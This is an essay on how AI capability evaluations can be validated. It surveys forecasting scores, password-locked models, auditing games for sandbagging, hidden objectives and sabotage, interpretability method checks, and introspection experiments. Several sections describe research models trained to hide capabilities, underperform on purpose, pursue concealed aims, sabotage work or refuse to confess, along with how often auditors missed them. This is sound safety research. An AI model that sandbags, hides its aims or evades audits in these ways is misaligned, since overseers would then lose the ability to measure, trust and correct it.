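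A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the bill becomes law and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The outcome shows whether the bill became law, but not whether 0.7 was the right probability. Unlike a single proof, a single good forecast is weak evidence of ability, because anyone might have guessed correctly. Suppose a model says 0.7 for many events, and 70% of them happen. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only 0.04 lower than that of someone who always says 0.5. The error varies so much from question to question that the evaluator would need about 80 independent questions for this advantage to be twice its standard error. Questions that all depend on one election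 aren't independent, so twenty of them would count as far fewer than twenty.

As with Lean statements, the evaluator has to word the question so that the event will settle the answer. If she asks whether the bill will "pass", people may disagree when only one chamber has approved it. A model that can search the internet might also copy the odds from a betting market, so its forecasts could be excellent without showing any judgement of its own.

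### Correct answers and the name of the capability

Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator could misdescribe what a score measures. FrontierMath Erdős tests whether a model can settle conjectures that others have posed, in areas that Erdős and Bloom favoured. Seven of the 68 conjectures, for example, are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums all differ. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that finding a good question is often harder than answering it, and the benchmark does not test that skill. A developer who described a high score as skill at mathematical research would be claiming more than the proofs establish.

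The bias benchmark BBQ has the same problem. Its scores followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias. An audit of its answer key would not detect the problem, because every answer could be correct.

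## The view that ground truth can be built into a model

Researchers can build ground truth into a model by training in a capability, an aim or an internal mechanism, so that they know it is there. They then test whether an evaluator who does not know about it can find it. This lets them check evaluations of things that even a perfect answer key does not show, such as how a model reached an answer or whether it could have done better. If the evaluator's method succeeds, researchers have some reason to trust it on models whose contents nobody knows.

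### Calibration and the experimenters' regress

Physicists do something similar when they calibrate an instrument by feeding it a signal of known strength. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. People judge an instrument good because it gives good results, and they judge the results good because a good instrument produced them. Collins held that calibration alone cannot break this circle, and that scientists escape it through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

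One of Collins's cases was the early search for gravitational waves, ripples in space produced by accelerating masses. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars, but others who built similar detectors found nothing. Nobody knew whether there were waves strong enough to detect, so nobody could identify the good detectors by their results. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists this as Collins's example of science in an extraordinary phase, in contrast to his study of people building a type of laser. The laser builders could tell more easily whether their device worked, because a laser either produces a powerful beam or doesn't.

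Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of how they interpret it. In Weber's case, they could give a bar a small electrostatic push of known energy and check whether the detector registered it. If a detector reliably picks up such pulses but records no waves, that counts against Weber's claim.

Collins replies that an electrostatic push is not a gravitational wave, so the test works only if the detector responds to both in the same way. On a Cardiff University page, he suggests that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing electrostatic calibration. Weber could even have rejected tests in which experimenters moved masses near the bar, because the gravitational pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from a distant source.

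The known signal will always differ from the unknown one in some way, but not every difference matters. Physicists had a well-tested theory of how metal bars vibrate, which gave them reason to expect a bar to respond similarly to the same energy from different sources. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of which differences between a planted capability and a naturally learned one matter.

### Capabilities behind a password

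The planted cases closest to capability evaluation come from an experiment on models that are now several generations old. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines how well fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, brings out an ability that a model does not show. Like the standard definition of a capability, the paper's definition counts a model as capable if it succeeds under some conditions, but it excludes prompts that supply the capability, such as a translation prompt that includes a French–English dictionary.

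Researchers collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They trained a model to imitate the strong answers when a password appeared in the prompt and the weak answers when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

The locked model's score with the password is the reference. Suppose a model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 55%. Fine-tuning has then recovered (55 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 90%, of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who reached 55% would not know whether the model could do much better. Experimenters using a locked model also don't have to decide which failures were real attempts, since they know that the model can solve many of the problems it gets wrong.

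Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on 3,837 programming problems and 12,500 mathematics problems, among other tasks. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. On a task that required explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the model up to its score with the password. Fine-tuning on the strong model's explanations did, so the result depended partly on whether the locked model could easily imitate the examples.

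Poor demonstrations were less effective. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often well below their known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem could get worse if models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations.

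An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In programming, this recovered most of the hidden performance when the weak answers were correct often enough. It did worse in mathematics when the weak model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

These abilities may have been easy to recover because the experimenters had hidden them under a thin layer of extra training. To test this, they trained small models that were locked from the start, on a toy task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. These models could also be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data. It is harder to answer the objection that a password is a very simple rule for when to perform well, while abilities that stay hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated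 ways.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

An evaluator may also need to know whether a model was underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They use "sandbagging" to mean a model concealing its true capabilities. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team tried to identify the underperforming ones without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

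The rules made sure that the red team's labels were correct. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with a password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model the red team had made it from. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

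In the first phase of the main game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three benign ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had labelled every model benign.

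Training was much better at restoring performance than at detecting sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagging model to its full performance on that test, in line with the earlier results on password-locked models. But the same training sometimes improved benign models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from the test before measuring them, which can give a better estimate of ability even if nobody can tell which models were sandbagging.

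The demonstrations restored a model's performance only if they came from tasks where it had been underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned on subjects outside the locked ones, although examples from one locked subject often unlocked others. An evaluator who does not know which abilities are missing would therefore need examples covering everything she wants to measure.

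Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rates because they had one blue team and ten models, including five from a simpler trial game. A team that guessed by coin toss would classify at most one of five models correctly about 19% of the time. The first phase is therefore weak evidence that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing, but it shows that those methods were not reliable enough to win under these rules.

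### Hidden aims

Researchers have used similar games to test whether auditors can discover a model's aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a chatbot they had trained to have a planted aim, which was to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it. A reward model is a second model that imitates human judgements and scores a chatbot's responses during training.

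The researchers first trained the chatbot on invented documents that attributed 52 biases to reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The chatbot also began to exploit the other five, which is evidence that it had learned the intended aim and not just 47 separate habits. After reading a news article about a new bias, it was more likely to act on the bias if the article attributed it to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians.

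The ground truth here is less certain than for a password. Experimenters can choose what to train a model on but not, directly, the aim it learns, so they had to infer that aim from its behaviour. The model's generalisation to new biases is good evidence that it learned the intended aim, but this evidence comes from the same type of test that an auditor might use.

Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace a strange behaviour to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them.

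| Team | Access | Found the aim | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | 14+ | 70+ |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Teams 1 and 2 used them successfully, but Marks and colleagues found that a simple search of the training data by meaning could have replicated Team 1's solution. All three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents, which made up about 1 in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts they received. Team 3 found one by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that kept recurring because the model that wrote the documents had a limited stock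 of fictional names. If a model picked up an aim in ordinary training, there might be no documents that describe it, and any that existed might not contain such a clue.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of this model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their methods on it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a new game at Anthropic with three models they had trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. They did not train the saboteurs to resist auditing. A human auditor using an automated agent identified all five models correctly within two hours.

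Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. It lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report, because all five models, including the benign ones, often misbehaved in other ways. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In this case, the data model was at fault, not the transcripts, and the researchers could recognise this because they knew which models were saboteurs.

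Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created many more planted cases for *AuditBench*. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

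An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue.

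The success rates behind that average varied widely with how the behaviour was planted. For models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them not to confess. For models trained on conversations, the tool's advantage over ordinary conversation was much smaller, and it largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Every group had the same list of behaviours, so much of the difference came from the method of planting.

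### Programs built into networks

To check readings of a model's internals, researchers need a different type of planted case, in which they know how the model computes its answer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built an early tool for this, Tracr, which translates short programs into transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers called MLPs, which process each position separately.

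One of their programs works out what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first marks each position with 1 if the letter is "x" and 0 if not. At each position, it then takes the average of the marks up to and including that point. For the input "xacx", it produces these values:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

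The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The first MLP writes the marks, and the second attention layer averages them. The network stores 14 numbers at each position, 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the fraction. If an interpretability method attributes the averaging to the first attention layer, the researcher knows it is wrong without checking against another method. Lindner and colleagues compare this to pointing a new microscope lens at familiar shapes.

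But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they often have more layers than they need and store more numbers at each position than trained transformers usually do. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the storage. The network for counting "x" worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also kept its near-perfect accuracy, but it changed its method, storing each item's target position as a single quantity instead of choosing from a list of labels. The network was more realistic, but the original program no longer described it exactly.

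Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new networks to follow a known circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a computation. They produced 86 small transformers, most based on compiled programs. During training, they ran a network on one input and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another input. Suppose the network is processing "xacx" and its marks are replaced with those for "aacx", which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The program would return 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 given those marks, so training pushes the network towards the same answers. They also replaced the activity of components outside the circuit and penalised the network if its answer changed, because those components might otherwise have contributed to the answer.

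They then scored five methods of finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can remove. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better.

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small internal changes, and the gradients in these networks were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because they trained each network until it followed the circuit perfectly on the validation data. A refined method that also uses gradients did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients cannot be the whole explanation.

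The circuits themselves are also in some doubt. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activity with its average value, only components in the circuit affected the answer, but when they set the activity to zero, components outside the circuit did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider setting activity to zero an unreliable test.

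Similar work continues outside language models. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used artificial images, tables and time series to score nine methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. They defined a part's true importance as the change in output when they removed it, because a model may ignore the part that the data's designers intended it to use. They found significant limitations in the methods. But their definition wrongly gives two parts an importance of zero if either is enough for the model to recognise an object, because removing only one changes nothing.

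### What success and failure on planted cases prove

Success on a planted case shows that a method can find a particular capability when experimenters have planted it in a particular way. The method may still fail on capabilities that arise in ordinary training, and Collins's rejoinder applies directly to that possibility.

Failures are also open to interpretation. Gupta and colleagues regard their small networks as an easy case, and argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in them will not give faithful results on large language models. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack, so it could fail on compiled models and still work on real ones. A researcher would have to find out why a method failed before discarding it.

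Even with a reliable detection rate, an evaluator can't work out how likely a flagged model is to be hiding something unless she knows how common such models are. Suppose a method flags 90% of models with a planted behaviour and 10% of benign ones, and works equally well on ordinary models. If half of all models have such a behaviour, a flagged model has a 90% chance of having one. If only 1 in 100 does, the chance is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Experimenters choose the proportion in a game, as the red team did when it made two of its five models sandbag, but nobody knows the proportion among models that developers release.

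## The view that the model's internal mechanism is the reference

On this view, evaluators should check a capability claim against the mechanism that produces the model's answers. If they could find an ordinary model's capabilities by looking inside it, they would not need models with planted ones. Interpretability researchers study such mechanisms, but they have to infer them from a network's weights and activity, and these inferences can be wrong too.

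### The causal account of validity

In 2004, the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, since a bath has a temperature and a hotter bath makes the mercury expand more. Agreement with other tests may be evidence of validity, but it is not part of the definition. On this account, the bias benchmark BBQ is a poor test of bias to the extent that its scores differ because models differ in reasoning.

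Behavioural tests often don't show why a model answered as it did. A model may write a correct median function because it worked out what a median is or because it memorised the code, and it would get the same mark either way. Interpretability seems to be the natural check because it involves looking for the cause directly.

Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models partly because the mechanisms found so far mostly concern narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. A defender of the account could conclude that nobody can validly measure reasoning in a language model, but Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because people find it useful to talk about capabilities when predicting what models do. The defender could instead identify reasoning with the behaviour itself. That defeats the account's purpose, because a model's behaviour on reasoning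 tasks does not cause its behaviour on other tasks, even if the two are correlated.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the open-weights model Gemma3-27B detects that researchers have altered its internal activity. The mechanism responds to alterations on many subjects, so it is more general than a representation of one bridge. However, it accounts for only one skill, which researchers measure with one kind of question. The result does not show that programming or reasoning has a single mechanism. The causal account may therefore work for a claim that a model can add, but not yet for the developer's claim that it can program.

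### What a probe can read

A linear probe is a common tool for reading a model's internals. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a list of numbers, h. Researchers collect these lists for many words with known labels, such as "noun" or "verb", and fit a table of weights A and a list of constants b so that Ah + b gives a score for every label. The probe picks the label with the highest score. If it labels words in new sentences accurately, researchers may conclude that the model represents grammar.

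The probe itself might instead have learned the grammar. If h identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun, whether or not the model represents nouns as a class. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

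They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because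 each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

Critics have questioned whether random labels are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but always has the same label in a control task. The best approach to the control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new type of probe that got 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that a representation can help with random labels by making words easy to tell apart, so a high score on the control task is not always due to the probe itself.

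Researchers can design a control for any shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they must have detected something other than position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

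*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. But a model can encode a property without using it. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activity whether a list has an even number of items, and the model then writes a median function that fails on even-length lists. The probe's accuracy shows that the information was present, but not whether the model used it when writing the code. To find that out, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the code changes.

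### Running the method on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking an interpretability method in a similar way, by running the whole method on a neural network that cannot contain the mechanism it is meant to find.

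In the paper's example, researchers set the weights of BERT, an early language model, at random, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" are good clues to whether a review is negative. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy on a trained model with its accuracy on a random one. This complements Hewitt and Liang's control, which keeps the network and randomises the labels.

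Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied the idea in 2018 to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Adebayo's team randomised a network's weights in stages and also trained networks on random labels. If a map explains why a network recognised a bird, it should change when the network can no longer recognise birds. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps depended on the image and not on anything the network had learned. A person could easily have mistaken a neat outline of a bird for an explanation.

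Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders, which two of the teams in the hidden-objectives game used. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a concept the model has learned. In the main experiments, the autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had numbers, and could use 32 of them for each word.

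There are too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe and grade them. In Heap's study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature based on passages that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages had activated the feature. Accurate judgements count as evidence that the feature is interpretable.

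Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies with random weights. In many settings, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models, and at the largest size the results overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave the trained model fresh random numbers for each word every time it appeared. This suggests that a feature in a random network can respond to "river" and be easy to describe because the network responds to the word consistently, even though it has learned nothing about rivers.

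Sparse autoencoders can still be useful despite this result. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that the features may correctly describe a simple computation that a random network performs, such as preserving structure in the text. Other researchers had found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap's own results show a wider gap for small models. The finding counts most strongly against using an average score as proof that a set of features reveals what a model has learned, but an evaluator who relies on one feature can still test it by changing it.

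### Changing the supposed mechanism

In an interchange intervention, a researcher starts with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. She then copies activity from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. InterpBench used this kind of copying in training.

Different algorithms can compute the exclusive-or function (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then returns 1 if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then returns 1 if either condition holds.

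| A | B | Either | Both | A alone | B alone | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons store "both". She runs the network on A = 1, B = 1, where the output should be 0, but replaces those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on A = 1, B = 0. "Either" is still 1 and "both" is now 0, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A probe could find "both" in neurons that the network ignores, but swapping their activity would not change the output.

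Passing this test does not prove that the algorithm is the only correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They tested only two algorithms on it, and each achieved perfect interchange accuracy in several places in the network. They also looked for circuits that could produce the network's answers alone, and found many that reproduced XOR without error. A single circuit had several consistent interpretations.

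Some of this ambiguity may come from the network rather than the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. Two explanations may then each be right about part of what the network does. Overdetermination also makes a failed intervention weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent, because another pathway may compensate for the one a researcher disables.

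Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control what the network does. That would satisfy many engineers, but it undermines the idea that the mechanism is a reference for behavioural tests, because researchers would then be judging the mechanism by how well it predicts behaviour. Interventions still provide evidence that ordinary tests do not, since they show what the model does when its internal state is different. Researchers who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require explanations to pass several kinds of test. Nobody has checked every explanation of a large language model in this way, so it is unclear how many would pass.

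The other main limit is that interventions can put a network in a state that never occurs naturally. Copied activity may not fit with the activity around it, and the combination can activate pathways that are normally inactive. The output then changes as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network ordinarily works.

Similar problems arise when researchers alter an input. Deletion, a common way to score saliency maps, replaces the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that how the methods ranked depended heavily on whether the pixels were replaced with zeros, an average, noise or something else.

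The same thing can happen even in a simple linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ seems more important. But adding random noise between 0 and 1 to x₁ changes the output by 1.5 on average, while adding it to x₂ changes the output by only 0.5, so x₁ seems more important. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, these two choices favour different families of methods. Neither choice is a mistake, but removing a feature and adding noise to it are different interventions, so a researcher has to say which one her explanation is about.

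They also examined insertion, which starts from a blank or noisy image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but networks reached 80% of the score while the images were still far from normal, so stability did not guarantee that the test was informative about normal images.

### Choosing a reference for explanations

Researchers who compare interpretability methods need a reference, and the choice of reference can determine which method scores best. Some use networks built to follow a known program, which are tidier than trained ones. Others use the effect of an intervention. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this with artificial data, partly to avoid unnatural inputs. Cutting the wings out of a photograph of a bird leaves a hole that may itself affect the network's output, but a generated picture can show the same bird without wings.

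For linear models, researchers often treat the model's weights as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this gives the same explanation for every input. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂, the reference always ranks x₁ first, even when x₁ is close to zero and x₂ accounts for nearly all of the output. Many scoring rules also use only the order of the features, so a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 has the same reference as one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature matters far more in the latter.

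Rawal and colleagues also object to using interventions as the reference. Popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP alter inputs and observe how the output changes. An evaluator who scores them by altering inputs in a similar way favors methods that share her assumptions, much as two multiple-choice tests may agree because they share a format.

Their alternative, AXE, uses no reference explanation. It measures how accurately someone could predict the model's output from the features that an explanation ranks highest, using only cases in the dataset. The idea comes from studies showing that users find explanations helpful when the explanations make a model's behaviour easier to predict. AXE also avoids unnatural inputs because it never alters a case.

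But judging an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output has the same problem as probes. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose alone, and the dataset includes another measurement that rises and falls with glucose. That measurement predicts the model's output nearly as well as glucose does, so an explanation that named it would score highly even though the model ignores it. Such an explanation may be good enough for a patient who wants to anticipate the model's decisions, but it would not satisfy Borsboom, because it does not identify what causes the output.

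### Checking what a model reports about itself

Researchers can also ask a model about its internal state. Models often invent such reports, and researchers normally don't know the true state to compare them with. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by putting a known state into the model, a technique he calls concept injection. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

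Lindsey made a "bread" vector by recording a model's activity as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activity while it answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought and named it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before writing the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the thought from its own text.

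Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

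Lindsey knows for certain whether he injected something, which makes the presence of an injection a good reference. The vector's meaning within the model is less certain. A strong injection of the "bread" vector makes the model talk about bread, but this is the kind of behavioural test the reference was supposed to improve on.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights. The table gives results for the best layer in each column.

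| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept correctly | False positives without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These figures are favourable because they leave out garbled and off-topic answers and, for Llama, injection strengths at which it rarely detected anything. The small number of control trials also makes it hard to rule out a true false-positive rate of several per cent.

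A more serious problem is that an injection can itself make a model say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. But the absence of false positives in trials without an injection makes the reports look more reliable than they are.

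The models were also poor at identifying the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Correct answers became much rarer when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, which suggests that many had come from the vector pushing the model towards the word. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

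*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a mechanism in Gemma that fits this interpretation. One group of features produces "no" by default. Other features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the first group, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends largely on different parts of the network, in later layers. This is the kind of evidence the causal account requires, because it connects a difference in the model's internal state to a difference in its report.

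It also shows how much the reports depend on training and prompting. When the researchers removed the activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied an injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator who relied on the model's first answers would have concluded that it could not detect injections.

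## The view that a score needs support only for a stated use

Qwen's first answers accurately showed what an unprepared user would hear from the model, but they were misleading about whether it could detect an injection. Some psychologists and philosophers think a test result is only ever valid for a particular inference or use. On their view, it makes no sense to ask whether a test accurately measures a capability until someone states what they want to conclude from the score or do with it.

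### Validity as an argument

The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity depends on the claims people base on a test and on the consequences of relying on them. Denny Borsboom, who defends the causal account, disagrees. But Salaudeen and colleagues note that several professional organisations for psychological and educational testing endorse a view like Messick's.

In 2013, Michael Kane described how to justify a particular use of a score. The evaluator first states the conclusion she wants to draw and every assumption that must hold for the score to support it, then looks for evidence for and against each assumption. Kane compared the steps between score and conclusion to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one step can leave the conclusion unsupported even if the others hold.

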